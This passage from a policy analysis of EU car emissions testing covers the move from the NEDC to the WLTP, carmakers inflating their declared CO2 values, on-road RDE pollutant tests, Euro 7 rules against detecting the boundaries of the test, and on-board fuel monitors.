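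The EU Court's reading closes most of this gap, but it may also prohibit sensible engineering. A carmaker that reduces recirculation to limit deposits over the years has a real reason, but the Court does not accept it. Even this broad reading does not ban high emissions in themselves. A car that emits more NOx uphill only because its engine is working harder has no defeat device, because no function has sensed the driving conditions and turned the emissions controls down. Both sides in London agreed that the cars did not have to meet the test's limits outside the test.

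Each reading also requires proof of something that is hard to prove. The narrow one requires proof of purpose. The Mercedes timer was revealing because its length matched the test so closely. A temperature threshold is weaker evidence, since engineers can usually give an ordinary reason for it, and the carmaker holds the documents that might show the real one, which are often more than ten years old.

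Under the broader definition, drivers have to prove that the software had an effect, but not that the carmaker was aiming at the test. If a car emits 0.17 g/km of NOx at 23°C and 0.60 g/km at 8°C, some of the increase may come from the cold itself, for example because the catalyst takes longer to warm up. To isolate the effect of the software, engineers would have to repeat the cold test with recirculation at its full rate, but this also changes how the fuel burns and how much soot forms. In the London case, experts restored the cars' original software and tested the cars in the laboratory and on the road. Cockerill found none of their methods for isolating the effect entirely satisfactory, and she held that an analysis on paper would usually not be enough.

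Road measurements like those in California can therefore reveal a problem, but under either reading they cannot prove on their own that a defeat device caused it. From 2017, the EU introduced a limit that applies on the road itself, and enforcing it does not require that proof.

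## What the new laboratory test changed

In September 2017 the EU began to replace the NEDC with the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), a laboratory test developed through the United Nations, by requiring new models to be approved under it. A year later the requirement covered all new cars, including models already on sale, according to Oeko-Institut's *Changeover NEDC to WLTP*. The requirements applied to larger vans a year later than to cars. The CO2 targets used NEDC values until the end of 2020, so for about three years new cars could have two official CO2 values.

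In 2015 the ICCT expected the new test, the WLTP, to roughly halve the gap between official and road emissions. Its press release, *Real-world vehicle fuel economy gap continues to widen in Europe*, also warned that the test could contain new loopholes that let the gap grow again.

### How the two tests differ

In *2025 and 2030 CO2 emission targets for Light Duty Vehicles* (2023), Suarez, Komnos and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describe how laboratories determine a WLTP value. The table compares the two procedures for an ordinary car.

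| | NEDC | WLTP |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Just under 20 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Distance | 11 km | 23.25 km |
| Average speed, with stops | 33.4 km/h | 46.5 km/h |
| Top speed | 120 km/h | 131 km/h |
| Time standing still | 23% | 13% |
| Mass on the rollers | A weight class | The car's own mass, with options and part of its load |
| Official value | One for the whole type | One for each car, depending on its equipment |
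| Temperature | 20 to 30°C | 23°C, with the result corrected to 14°C |
| Starter battery | No specific rule | Correction for energy taken from or added to the battery |
| Driver's deviations from the schedule | Allowed within limits | Allowed within limits, with a correction |
| Declared CO2 value | Up to 4% below the measurement | Never below the measurement |

The new cycle has harder acceleration and more fast driving. A stop/start system improves the result less because the car stands still for a smaller part of the test. Low-resistance tyres also help slightly less. For the 1,400 kg car in the earlier example, cutting rolling resistance by 10% reduces total resistance by 8% at the NEDC's average speed and by 6 to 7% at the WLTP's.

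The test mass now includes the car's optional equipment, plus 25 kg and 15% of the load the car may carry. Suppose a car weighs 1,300 kg with its driver and fuel, has 60 kg of options and may weigh at most 1,850 kg. Subtracting the options and the 25 kg leaves a load of 465 kg, and 15% of that is about 70 kg. The laboratory therefore tests the car at 1,455 kg, which is 155 kg more than the basic car. TNO estimates that 200 kg changes CO2 emissions by 4 to 5%, so the extra 155 kg would raise them by 3 to 4%. Carmakers can no longer gain from the weight classes, or from removing a few kilograms to reach a lower one.

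Optional equipment also affects air drag and rolling resistance. Testing every combination would take too long, so carmakers group cars with the same engine and gearbox into a family. They test the version that needs the most energy to drive the cycle and usually also the version that needs the least. The value for any other car in the family lies on a straight line between the two:

CO2 = CO2(low) + K × (CO2(high) − CO2(low))

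Here K is how far the car's energy demand lies between those of the low and high versions. If the low version emits 120 g/km and the high version 132 g/km, a car 40% of the way from low to high gets an official value of 124.8 g/km.

The same approach applies to the road load, which carmakers measure for a high and a low version. Each car's road load now takes into account the size and energy class of its tyres, so fitting narrow tyres to the test car no longer lowers the figure for cars sold with wide ones. The two coast-down runs must also use the same stretch of track in opposite directions or, where that is impossible, stretches whose slopes nearly cancel out, so the car can no longer roll downhill on both runs. Carmakers still choose the track and prepare the car, so outsiders have to repeat the test to check the road load.

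Three corrections address small techniques that lowered results in the laboratory. The first adds the fuel the engine would have needed to replace energy drawn from the starter battery, so starting with a full battery no longer lowers the result. The second removes the benefit of driving slightly slower than the schedule. The third converts the result to 14°C, the average outdoor temperature in Europe, so a warm laboratory helps much less. Winter driving still uses more fuel than the official figure.

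The WLTP calculates the gear changes for manual cars from each car's data, instead of using fixed ones as the old test did. This is more realistic, but the calculation includes a reserve of engine power, and a larger reserve keeps the car in a lower gear for longer.

The value a carmaker declares can't be lower than the measured one. It must be at least 1% higher after one test and 0.5% higher after two, and after three it can equal the measured value. There is no upper limit, because nobody expected a carmaker to want a higher figure than it needed.

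Some weaknesses remain. The WLTP still follows a fixed schedule that carmakers know in advance, so they can design engines to do well on it, and software could recognise it. Air conditioning is still off during the test. Transport & Environment's *Ending the cheating and collusion* argues that all laboratory tests leave too much to interpretation and lack independent supervision. For nitrogen oxides, the EU supplemented the new laboratory test with tests on public roads.

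### Why a higher figure paid during the changeover

The same car usually has a higher CO2 value under the WLTP than under the NEDC. Without an adjustment, the target of 95 g/km would have become much stricter overnight. The EU therefore converted each carmaker's target using the carmaker's own results for cars registered in 2020. Leaving aside changes in vehicle weight, the formula was:

target for 2021 = NEDC target for 2020 × (average WLTP value in 2020 ÷ average NEDC value in 2020)

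Later targets depended on the same values. In 2017 the Commission proposed that average emissions in 2025 should be 15% lower than in 2021, without naming a figure in grams. Higher WLTP values at the start would therefore allow cars to emit more in 2025.

Carmakers therefore had reason to want a low NEDC value, which helped them meet the target for 2020, and a high WLTP value for the same car, which made every later target easier to meet. Suppose a carmaker's cars average 95 g/km under the NEDC and 110 g/km under the WLTP. If it declares 110 g/km, its target for 2021 is 110. If it declares 4.8% more, the target is about 115. In 2021 it can go back to declaring 110 g/km and be 5 g/km below its target without changing any of its cars. With a penalty of €95 per gram, this saves about €500 per car for a company that would otherwise miss its target by that much.

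Oeko-Institut, a German environmental research institute, pointed out the problem in October 2017. In *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* (2018), it wrote that the Commission had "unintentionally created a huge incentive" to reach high WLTP values.

The conversion rules anticipated the familiar abuse of understating emissions. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017), the Commission could increase a carmaker's average if random tests showed that its declared NEDC values were too low. The rules had no similar penalty for WLTP values that were too high.

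### What the Commission found in 2018

In July 2018 the EU's commissioners for industry and climate sent a letter and a background paper to the Austrian government, which then held the EU presidency, and to two members of the European Parliament. Transport & Environment obtained both documents and summarised them in *European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests*. The group disclosed them on 25 July, according to Agence Europe's *'Dieselgate'*.

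The JRC examined 114 sets of test data and found that the declared WLTP value was on average 4.5% above the measured one. These figures come from *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* by BVRLA, which represents British vehicle rental and leasing companies.

The JRC also found some evidence that carmakers had raised the measurement itself by setting up the car differently for each test. Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* lists the settings, and the table shows them alongside the earlier techniques for lowering the NEDC result.

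| | To lower the NEDC result | To raise the WLTP result |
|---|---|---|
| Starter battery | Fully charged before the test | Depleted before the test |
| Stop/start system | Working | Switched off |
| Gear changes | Higher gears where possible | Shift patterns that burn more fuel |
| Declared value | Up to 4% below the measurement | 4.5% above the measurement on average |

These are largely the same techniques in reverse. Carmakers had spent years lowering their official CO2 figures, and some began raising them as soon as higher figures became more valuable. Firms will move a measure in whichever direction benefits them, so a regulator that guards only against figures that are too low can miss those that are too high.

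The evidence for the four techniques varies in strength. The test records show the gap between declared and measured values, but the summaries do not show how many carmakers depleted batteries or switched off stop/start systems, or how much this added to the results. Carmakers denied any trickery.

Transport & Environment illustrated the effect with a car that emits 100 g/km in a proper WLTP test. It assumed that the test settings add 5% and the declaration another 4.5%, for a total of about 110 g/km. A 15% cut from 110 gives a target of 93.5 g/km, which is only 6.5% below the proper test result, so more than half of the intended reduction is lost. The 5% is the least certain part of the example. With the 4.5% alone, the real cut would be about 11%.

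#### Ordinary reasons for a high declaration

Carmakers normally declare somewhat higher emissions than they measure, because authorities later check cars from the production line, and a car that emits more than its declared value can fail. Suarez and colleagues accept this reason. The WLTP was also new, and carmakers and testers were still learning how to use it.

Chatzipanagi, Pavlovic and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of WLTP introduction on CO2 emissions from M1 and N1 vehicles*, looked at 166 vehicle families from the first year of the new test. The declared CO2 value for the high version was less than 5% above the measured value for about 70% of the families, 5 to 10% above for 26%, and 10 to 20% above for the remaining 4%. Fear of failing a later check could explain most of the small margins, but it is a weaker explanation for the largest ones.

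The differences between companies support the same conclusion. Suarez and colleagues found that in 2020 Hyundai and Kia declared values that were on average less than 2% above the measured ones, while Seat and Ford's German company declared values more than 6% above. All four faced the same production checks, so a 6% margin was not technically necessary.

Transport & Environment went further and argued that carmakers must have colluded. It reasoned that a higher official value means higher taxes for the buyer, so no company would inflate its figures unless its competitors did the same. This is not a strong inference. Some countries, including Britain and France, went on taxing cars by their NEDC values until 2020, so a higher WLTP value did not raise buyers' taxes there. Each carmaker also gained from its own higher WLTP values, because they determined its own targets for 2021 to 2024. The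 targets from 2025 depend instead on the industry average, which one company can hardly move alone. The large differences in margins also fit poorly with an agreement between all carmakers.

### The correction and its limits

The Commission changed the conversion rules in December 2018. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2043* (2018) required carmakers to report measured as well as declared WLTP values for all new cars registered in 2020. It also set conditions for the tests used in the conversion:

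- Fuel-saving technology that is meant to work during the test, such as stop/start, had to be on in both the WLTP and the NEDC test.
- Cars with automatic gearboxes had to use the same driving mode in both tests.
- The battery correction applied to every result, without the exception that the original rules allowed.
- The extra reserve of engine power in the gear-change calculation could not exceed 20%.

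For models already approved, carmakers had to show that their tests had met these conditions. If an authority could not confirm this, the carmaker had to retest the car or, if only the battery correction was missing, correct the result.

If a carmaker failed to report its measured values in time, the Commission assigned every car in a family the value measured for the family's low version, if that measurement existed. This produced a lower starting point, so withholding data did not make the later targets easier.

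The 2019 CO2 regulation made the second part of the correction by basing the targets for 2025 onward on the measured values from 2020 instead of the declared ones.

Suarez and colleagues did the calculation with data on 11.4 million cars, almost 98% of those that counted. In 2020, the declared values for cars other than electric ones averaged 4.8% above the measured values. The declared WLTP values were 21% above the NEDC values, while the measured WLTP values were about 16% above them. Roughly a quarter of the apparent increase from the NEDC to the WLTP therefore came from what carmakers declared rather than from the new test.

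With the measured values, the starting point for later targets was 110.1 g/km, and the 15% reduction gives a 2025 target of 93.6 g/km. With the declared values, the starting point would have been about 115 g/km and the target would have been about 98 g/km, so the correction made the 2025 target stricter by roughly 4 g/km. A Council of the EU presentation on a proposed revision of the targets still uses 110.1 g/km as the reference point.

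The correction did not cover the years 2021 to 2024. The targets for those years still depended on the declared values, so carmakers still benefited from declaring high values in 2020. They seem to have kept doing so. The average margin was 4.5% in the Commission's data of 2018 and 4.8% in 2020, after the new rules had come into force. In the first edition of *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, Dornoff, Tietge and Mock (2020) found that WLTP values were about 21% higher than NEDC values for 2018, and they expected the ratio to change noticeably from 2019 onwards. The ratio for 2020 was the same, although the two samples differ.

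Carmakers could also raise the measured starting point by testing only the high version of a family, which gives every car in the family the value of the one that uses the most fuel. Chatzipanagi and colleagues found that 18% of 1,500 families had no low version and named this as one possible way to increase WLTP values. The Commission monitored the number of such families. In the 2020 data, most carmakers that tested only high versions had a fairly low ratio of WLTP to NEDC values, so the practice does not seem to have distorted the targets much.

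### The first results from drivers

The WLTP brought official CO2 figures much closer to cars' emissions on the road. Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge (2024), in the next edition of the same ICCT report, compared official CO2 values with fuel records from German drivers on Spritmonitor. They matched about 162,600 petrol, diesel and hybrid cars (excluding plug-in hybrids) built between 2011 and 2022 with official data for the same model, fuel and engine power. For cars built in 2018, the average gap was 32.7% under the NEDC and 7.7% under the WLTP.

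The gap then grew again, to 12.3% for cars built in 2021 and 14.1% for those built in 2022. Official WLTP values fell by 7.3% between 2018 and 2022, while emissions on the road fell by 2.3%. Of the nine largest brands, Mercedes had the smallest gap in 2022, at 11%, and Opel the largest, at 21%.

Part of this growth may be an effect of the changeover, because declaring too high a value makes the gap look smaller. If carmakers declared 4.5% more than they measured in 2018, the gap between the measured values and the road was already about 12.5% that year. From 2021 they no longer had a reason to inflate their figures and had good reason to lower them. If the extra margin had disappeared by 2022, this alone would explain about 5 of the 6.4 percentage points of growth. Some margin probably remained, so the true share is likely to be smaller. The rise from 8 to 14% is therefore weaker evidence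 of a new round of tuning than it appears, although drivers still did not get most of the official improvement.

Dornoff and colleagues also compared cars built in 2022 with those built in 2009, when the EU adopted its first binding CO2 targets. They divided the WLTP values by 1.21 to make them comparable with NEDC values.

| Germany, excluding plug-in hybrids and electric cars | 2009 | 2022 | Change |
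|---|---|---|---|
| Official CO2 value, as NEDC equivalent | 146 g/km | 118 g/km | −19.5% |
| Emissions on the road | 172 g/km | 162 g/km | −5.8% |

The reduction on the road over those 13 years was less than a third of the official one. The 1.21 ratio comes from the period when declared values were high. Dividing instead by 1.16, the ratio based on measured values, gives an official reduction of about 16%, still far more than the 5.8% on the road. The 2026 edition by Díaz and colleagues revises the levels, but the road reduction is again less than half the official one.

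The European carmakers' association, ACEA, objected that the drivers' data did not fully represent reality. *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*, on e-mc2.gr, reports ACEA's argument that fuel meters inside the cars are the only official EU source. Those meters had collected data only since 2021, which ACEA considered too short a period to show a trend. ACEA added that laboratory tests are mainly meant to let customers compare cars.

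ACEA is right that the data for recent years are thin. The sample includes about 15,200 WLTP cars built in 2018 but only about 2,700 built in 2022, because many newer cars had not yet been driven far enough to be included. Estimates from small samples can be far off. The 2020 edition, based on only 526 cars, put the gap for 2018 at 14%, nearly twice the later figure.

The objection supports the carmakers' case less when it comes to the size of the gap. Preliminary data from the official meters put the average gap at about 22% for cars registered in 2021, well above the 12.3% from Spritmonitor, so the drivers' records are more likely to understate the gap than to exaggerate it.

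## Testing pollutants on public roads

Alongside the new laboratory test, the EU introduced the Real Driving Emissions (RDE) test, which measures the toxic pollutants a car emits in ordinary traffic. New car models have had to pass it since 1 September 2017. It sets limits for NOx and the number of particles in the exhaust.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre first looked at on-road testing in 2007, before the Volkswagen scandal. Its measurements had indicated excess NOx from diesel cars since 2012, according to its *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023). The rules came in four packages between 2016 and 2018, according to DieselNet's *EU* page on RDE testing. The first package only required carmakers to measure and report emissions. The second added a NOx limit and went to a vote in October 2015, a month after the scandal broke.

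### The trip

Engineers fit a portable emissions measurement system to the car. A meter at the tailpipe measures the flow of exhaust, and analysers measure the concentration of each pollutant in it. Multiplying the flow by the concentration of NOx gives the mass of NOx emitted each second. A satellite receiver records the car's position and speed, and a small weather station records the air temperature.

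A driver then takes the car through a town, along country roads and onto a motorway in one trip of 90 to 120 minutes. Suarez-Bertoa, Astorga and colleagues (2019), in *On-road vehicle emissions beyond RDE conditions*, a report for the JRC, list the main conditions for a valid trip:

| Condition | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance | More than 16 km on each of the three kinds of road |
| Share of the distance | Urban 29 to 44%, rural and motorway 23 to 43% each |
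| Urban driving | Average speed of 15 to 40 km/h, standing still for 6 to 30% of the time |
| Motorway driving | At least 5 minutes above 100 km/h, normally no faster than 145 km/h |
| Air temperature | −7 to 35°C (at least −2°C for the first cars approved with RDE) |
| Altitude | Up to 1,300 m |
| Climbing | Up to 1,200 m per 100 km |
| Load | Up to 90% of the car's maximum weight |
| Air conditioning and other equipment | As in everyday use |

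The rules also limit how hard the driver may accelerate. Whenever the car gains speed, software multiplies its speed by its acceleration. A car travelling at 50 km/h and accelerating at 1 m/s² scores 13.9 m²/s³. The trip is invalid if more than 5% of these scores exceed a set ceiling. A second measure excludes driving that is too gentle.

### From the trip to a pass or fail

After the trip, software divides the recording into overlapping stretches, called windows, and compares the CO2 emitted in each with the car's CO2 emissions in the WLTP. If too few windows are within the permitted margin, the trip does not count because the driving was not normal enough.

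For a valid trip, the result is usually just the measured NOx divided by the distance. If the car emitted far more CO2 than in the WLTP (DieselNet gives 20 to 30% more as the threshold), the software reduces the NOx result to allow for an unusually demanding trip. The result must then stay within this limit, both for the whole trip and for the urban part alone:

on-road limit = conformity factor × Euro 6 limit

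The on-road limit is the laboratory limit, which is 80 mg/km of NOx for diesel cars, multiplied by a conformity factor. Suppose a diesel car emits 100 mg/km over the whole trip and 120 mg/km in town, and its CO2 emissions require no correction to these figures. The car passes with a factor of 2.1, which sets the limit at 168 mg/km, but fails with a factor of 1.43 because its urban emissions exceed the limit of 114 mg/km.

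The first three packages left more room for adjustment because testers could choose between two calculation methods, one of which sorted the data by engine power and recalculated the result. The fourth package replaced both with the simpler rule above. The remaining correction is more likely to apply when a car's laboratory CO2 result is low. Tuning a car for the WLTP can therefore make its NOx test slightly easier, but only if the car uses much more fuel on the road than in the laboratory.

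### Why the test is harder to tune for

Most techniques that worked on the rollers fail on the road. The car carries its real weight and pushes against real air, so a favourable coast-down or inertia class doesn't help. Software that detects a test by comparing distance and time with stored curves doesn't work either, because traffic makes every trip different.

The limit also applies to every valid trip, whereas under the NEDC a carmaker had to prepare for only one driving schedule. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016), the first package, states that a single test at approval cannot cover the full range of traffic and weather, and relies on later tests of cars in use. A carmaker may pick a mild day and a calm driver for the approval test, but an authority can later test the same model on a cold morning with four people in it. The safest course is therefore to make the emission control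 work across the whole range of conditions.

The range of conditions allowed in a valid road test is public, so a carmaker can design to its limits. Because a car's own sensors measure temperature, air pressure and speed, the carmaker could keep the exhaust cleaning fully active at −7°C, reduce it at −8°C and still pass every valid test. This matters less than the same tactic under the NEDC, because far fewer journeys in Europe take place below −7°C than below the old test's minimum of 20°C. The limits on acceleration and climbing are a greater concern, since people accelerate hard and drive up steep hills all year round.

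The RDE test can also understate emissions on short trips. A catalyst cleans poorly until it is warm, and at first the RDE result left out the cold start. The third package included it, but the urban part of a test is long, so the extra emissions are averaged over many kilometres. Suppose a cold engine emits an extra 480 mg of NOx before the catalyst works. This adds 15 mg/km over an urban part of 32 km, but 120 mg/km on a 4 km drive to the shops.

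### The dispute over the conformity factor

The factor has fallen with each stage of the Euro 6 rules:

| Stage | Factor for NOx | On-road limit for diesel cars | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP | 2.1 | 168 mg/km | September 2017 |
| Original plan for Euro 6d | 1.5 | 120 mg/km | Replaced before it applied |
| Euro 6d | 1.43 | 114 mg/km | January 2020 |
| Euro 6e | 1.10 | 88 mg/km | September 2023 |

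According to the JRC, the factor was meant to account for the uncertainty of the test procedure and of the portable instruments, which are less precise than laboratory ones. Without an allowance, a car that really emits just under 80 mg/km could fail because the instrument reads too high. But the allowance also lets a car that really emits 110 mg/km pass, as with the old 4% tolerance on declared CO2 values.

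This argument supports a margin about as large as the measurement error, but the temporary factor of 2.1 allowed much more. The rules defined the planned factor of 1.5 as 1 plus a margin of 0.5 for uncertainty. The other 0.6 must have had a different purpose, presumably to give carmakers time to improve their cars. The JRC's later reviews put the necessary margin at 0.32 in 2020 and 0.23 in 2021, according to DieselNet.

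Paris, Brussels and Madrid challenged the factor in court. They argued that the Commission had no right to set limits looser than the Euro 6 standard, which the European Parliament and the member states had adopted. The Commission answered that the on-road limits had to allow for statistical and technical uncertainty. It also argued that the cities could not bring the case, because the rules did not directly concern them.

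The cities won in the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, on 13 December 2018. According to its press release, *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018), the court reasoned that the Euro 6 limits are an essential part of the law and apply in real driving, so the Commission could not change them in a technical regulation. The court left open whether technical problems might justify some adjustment, but held that an adjustment this large made it impossible to know whether a car met Euro 6. To avoid a legal gap, it kept the factor in force for twelve months after the appeal deadline passed or an appeal failed.

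In June 2019 the Commission asked the legislature to restore the factors. Parliament wanted to abolish them by 30 September 2022 and judge cars by the raw results. The Council, which represents the member states, replied that the instruments were still inaccurate and that abolishing the factors without scientific evidence would be inappropriate. The two sides had still not agreed by April 2021.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission had meanwhile appealed, and on 13 January 2022 the Court of Justice dismissed the cities' case. According to *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (2022), the EU law that stops countries from blocking approved cars concerns their sale and registration, and does not prevent a city from restricting traffic to protect the environment. The factor therefore did not directly affect the cities' powers, so they had no right to challenge it.

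The cities lost the case but kept the power to ban polluting cars, including those that had passed the RDE test. The Court of Justice did not decide whether the Commission had been entitled to set the factor or whether 2.1 was too generous. Road results support the critics' view that it was too generous. Some diesel cars already met the limit of 80 mg/km on the road before RDE applied, so the technology did not require a transitional limit as loose as 168 mg/km, although many models needed time for a redesign.

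### Diesel cars before and after RDE

*Does the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC) really fail to capture* summarises tests of 78 Euro 6 diesel cars that the British, French and German approval authorities ran after the Volkswagen scandal. Apart from a few minor exceptions, every car passed the NEDC in the laboratory. When drivers followed the same speed schedule on the road with a warm engine, the cars emitted 377 mg/km of NOx on average, 4.7 times the limit of 80 mg/km, so faster driving can't explain the difference. Carmakers blamed the cold, since the average temperature was 10°C, but 16% of the cars stayed below the limit.

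The ICCT reviewed about 1,400 government tests, run under controlled conditions, of diesel cars approved before RDE. It classed NOx emissions as "suspicious" in 85% of the tests on Euro 5 cars and 77% of those on Euro 6 cars, and took this as a sign of a probable defeat device. The ICCT set the threshold for "suspicious" itself, and whether such a car has a defeat device depends on which court's definition applies. The tests still show that very high emissions were common across the market.

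Since 2015, the JRC has used portable instruments to test 117 petrol and diesel cars on the road, about a quarter of them approved before RDE. Some of the older diesels emitted several grams of NOx per kilometre. All of the roughly 90 cars approved with RDE met their on-road limits within the permitted conditions. Those limits include the conformity factor, so some of these cars may still have emitted more than 80 mg/km.

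Suarez-Bertoa and colleagues drove ten diesel cars on several routes in northern Italy to see what happens outside the permitted conditions. The harder drives used the same routes as the valid trips, but with acceleration scores about 50% higher. The hill route climbed 1,830 m per 100 km. The table shows average NOx emissions in mg/km.

| Car | Approved with RDE | Valid trips | Harder driving | Hill route |
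|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiat 500X | No | 476 | 702 | 639 |
| Peugeot Partner | No | 552 | 784 | 405 |
| Kia Sportage | No | 569 | 1,005 | 641 |
| Volkswagen Golf | No | 147 | 645 | 203 |
| BMW 530d | No | 33 | 85 | 59 |
| Mercedes C220d | No | 78 | 300 | 93 |
| Škoda Superb | No | 13 | 39 | 31 |
| Peugeot 308 | Yes | 60 | 188 | 72 |
| Volvo XC40 | Yes | 57 | 319 | 51 |
| Ford Focus | Yes | 119 | 338 | not tested |

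On valid trips, the three cars approved with RDE averaged 79 mg/km, compared with 267 mg/km for the other seven. Three of those seven already had low emissions although they did not have to pass RDE, perhaps because their makers had designed them with the coming test in mind.

Harder driving raised emissions to 3.6 times the valid-trip average for the three RDE cars and to 1.9 times for the others. This is consistent with carmakers designing the newer cars to control emissions only within the test's driving limits. The evidence is weak, because there were only three such cars, hard acceleration produces more NOx in any diesel engine, and a very clean car can easily show a large percentage increase. The Škoda emitted only 39 mg/km when driven the same way, so high emissions outside the test's limits are not inevitable.

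Cold and altitude had less effect. The researchers also drove the Peugeot 308 and a petrol Citroën C3 on winter routes in the Alps, at −5 to −7°C and altitudes of up to 2,040 m. Both cars emitted more NOx than in mild weather but still met the on-road limit.

The RDE test requires laboratories to record carbon monoxide but sets no on-road limit for it. One small petrol car, a Lancia Ypsilon, emitted 988 mg/km on trips that met the test's rules and 7,551 mg/km in harder driving, compared with a laboratory limit of 1,000 mg/km. The researchers suspect that some engines use extra fuel to keep the catalyst from overheating, or that some catalysts are too small. The Lancia also emitted the most particles, and the particle limit does not apply to its older type of fuel injection. Carmakers have greatly reduced the NOx and particles that the test limits, but they have had less reason to control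 emissions that it does not limit.

Remote sensing equipment shines a beam of light across the road and analyses the exhaust of each passing car. It records only a moment of each journey, but it can cover a very large number of cars. Nothing is attached to the cars and their owners are driving normally, so the carmaker cannot prepare a car for the measurement, either directly or through its software. IVL's *Real-driving emissions from diesel passenger cars measured by remote sensing* compared more than 200,000 such records from four countries with results from portable instruments and found that the averages agreed well.

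In the summer of 2018, the TRUE Initiative's *On-road motor vehicle emissions in Paris* (2019) measured more than 180,000 vehicles at three sites. Euro 6 diesel cars emitted six times as much NOx as their laboratory limit allowed and 4.8 times as much as Euro 6 petrol cars. Few of these diesels can have passed the RDE test, which had applied to new models for less than a year. Auto Express' *New "impossible to cheat" emissions rating system launches* reports that ACEA criticised another TRUE study for the same reason and added that the latest diesels were very clean.

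Later data largely support ACEA on this point. TU Dresden's *3 Lessons from the diesel emission scandal* (2025) plots, by model year, roadside measurements taken across Europe between 2013 and 2023. NOx emissions from new diesel cars had fallen almost to the level of petrol cars, and the university calls the first RDE stage "both overdue and very successful". Measurements in Edinburgh and Glasgow showed that average NOx emissions from diesel cars fell by 60% with that stage, but most of the newer cars still emitted more than the standard allows.

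Transport & Environment (2018) argued that many RDE-approved diesels were still not clean when customers drove them. The JRC's tests with harder driving give this claim some support. But even in harder driving, those three cars emitted less than the three dirtiest older cars did on an ordinary trip, so emissions on the road have improved.

### Checks on cars already in use

Regulation 2018/858 requires member states and the Commission to test cars already on the market, both in the laboratory and on the road. The testers also look for defeat devices. The JRC has carried out these checks for the Commission since September 2020 and selects models by sales, technology and risk.

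Carmakers and the approving authorities also have a separate duty, called in-service conformity, to show that cars still meet the limits after up to five years or 100,000 km. Since 2019 this has included RDE tests. Sweden's transport agency, Transportstyrelsen, for example, publishes its own tests of cars it has approved, including Ford and Hyundai models, in its *In-Service Conformity Report 2025* (2025).

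Testing customers' cars after approval makes it risky for a manufacturer to submit a specially prepared car for the approval test. In 2023 the Joint Research Centre found no violations in the standard laboratory and on-road tests. This is encouraging, but the centre had tested only about 120 cars over several years, and a standard test cannot detect a function that becomes active just outside the test's conditions.

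### What Euro 7 changes

The next set of limits, Euro 7, applies to new models from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars a year later. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025) contains the test procedures. RDE results must not exceed the Euro 7 limit, and there is no longer a separate, higher limit for the road. However, the calculation follows a United Nations regulation that keeps the instrument margins of Euro 6e, so for a limit of 80 mg/km, a reading of up to about 88 mg/km would presumably still pass.

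The checks on cars in use now extend to ten years or 200,000 km, twice as long as before, with somewhat looser limits for the oldest cars. The instruments must also count smaller particles than before, down to about 10 nanometres. Carmakers can declare a maximum below the legal limit, and authorities then hold the car to that lower figure. This lets a carmaker show buyers that its car is cleaner than required.

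The larger change concerns the edge of the test. The regulation describes two kinds of manipulation that authorities should look for:

- **Boundary detection:** the car reduces its emission control when temperature, altitude, trip length or driving style passes the limits of the test.
- **Test detection:** the car responds to the test equipment, for example to higher pressure at the tailpipe, an object behind the rear parking sensors or a recorder on the diagnostic port.

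Authorities can vary the test conditions to find cars that detect the boundaries of the test. The regulation deliberately does not fix the variations, so that carmakers cannot predict them. The emission limits do not apply outside the normal conditions, so testers compare those results with separate thresholds and look for changes in the car's behaviour that the carmaker did not document.

Carmakers may still reduce emission control in some conditions, for example when it is too cold to inject urea solution. Building on a Euro 6 procedure, Euro 7 requires them to explain each such function before approval, including when it switches on and how much it adds to emissions, unless it is exempt, for instance because it does not push emissions over the limit. The authority may approve a function only if the technology, rather than the boundary of the test conditions, determines the switching point.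 The carmaker therefore has to justify a temperature threshold in advance, whereas in the London diesel case drivers had to prove years later why a carmaker had chosen one. The car also has to signal through its diagnostic port when such a function is active, so an independent tester can tell a declared function from a hidden one.

The effect of these powers depends largely on how authorities use them. The full explanation of each function remains confidential, and the screening tests are optional. Models with a valid Euro 6e approval can move to Euro 7 without new tests if the carmaker declares that they comply and the technical service accepts the earlier results. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to Euro 7 and Regulation 2018/858 to simplify testing, according to the accompanying *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025).

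## Monitors inside the car and the dispute over plug-in hybrids

The on-road test covers toxic pollutants, but a car's official CO2 figure still comes from the laboratory. To compare that figure with everyday driving, the EU has required a fuel meter in nearly all new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars since January 2021. This on-board monitor records fuel use and distance for the life of the car, on every kind of journey, so carmakers have no fixed driving schedule or temperature range to design for.

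### What the monitors record

In most cars, the monitor stores the total fuel burned and the total distance driven. The Commission divides the fuel by the distance and converts the result into CO2 emissions. A petrol car that has burned 700 litres over 10,000 km has used 7 litres per 100 km, which corresponds to about 159 g of CO2 per km.

A plug-in hybrid has both an engine and a battery that the owner can charge from the grid. According to the European Commission's working document on its first results, the car's monitor also records how much electricity the car has taken from the grid, and how far it has driven on its battery with the engine off and with the engine running. It records the distance driven and fuel used in a mode that uses the engine to recharge the battery.

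Carmakers collect the readings wirelessly or when a car is serviced or repaired. Since May 2023, inspectors have also had to read the monitors during periodic roadworthiness tests. Carmakers and national authorities send the readings to the European Environment Agency every year with each car's identification number, so the Commission can match the car with its official value. Owners can refuse to share their data. According to Díaz and colleagues, the agency had not published any readings from roadworthiness tests as of June 2026.

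The published sample is therefore not random. A carmaker with wireless connections can report a car's data within months, while others have to wait until the car is taken to a workshop. The data cover older cars best, and probably include too many expensive models among the newest ones. Carmakers also supply the monitors and pass on the readings. They must show that the monitors are accurate at type approval and in production checks, but readings from roadworthiness tests would be a useful second source.

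Euro 7 requires new models to send their readings wirelessly, which should shorten the delay. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1764* (2026) does not require battery-electric cars to have a monitor until 2030.

### The Commission's results and the ICCT's

The European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024) contains the first results, for cars registered in 2021:

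| | Share of 2021 cars covered | Official (g/km) | Road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol | 5.0% | 145.3 | 179.8 | 23.7% |
| Diesel | 9.8% | 153.2 | 181.0 | 18.1% |
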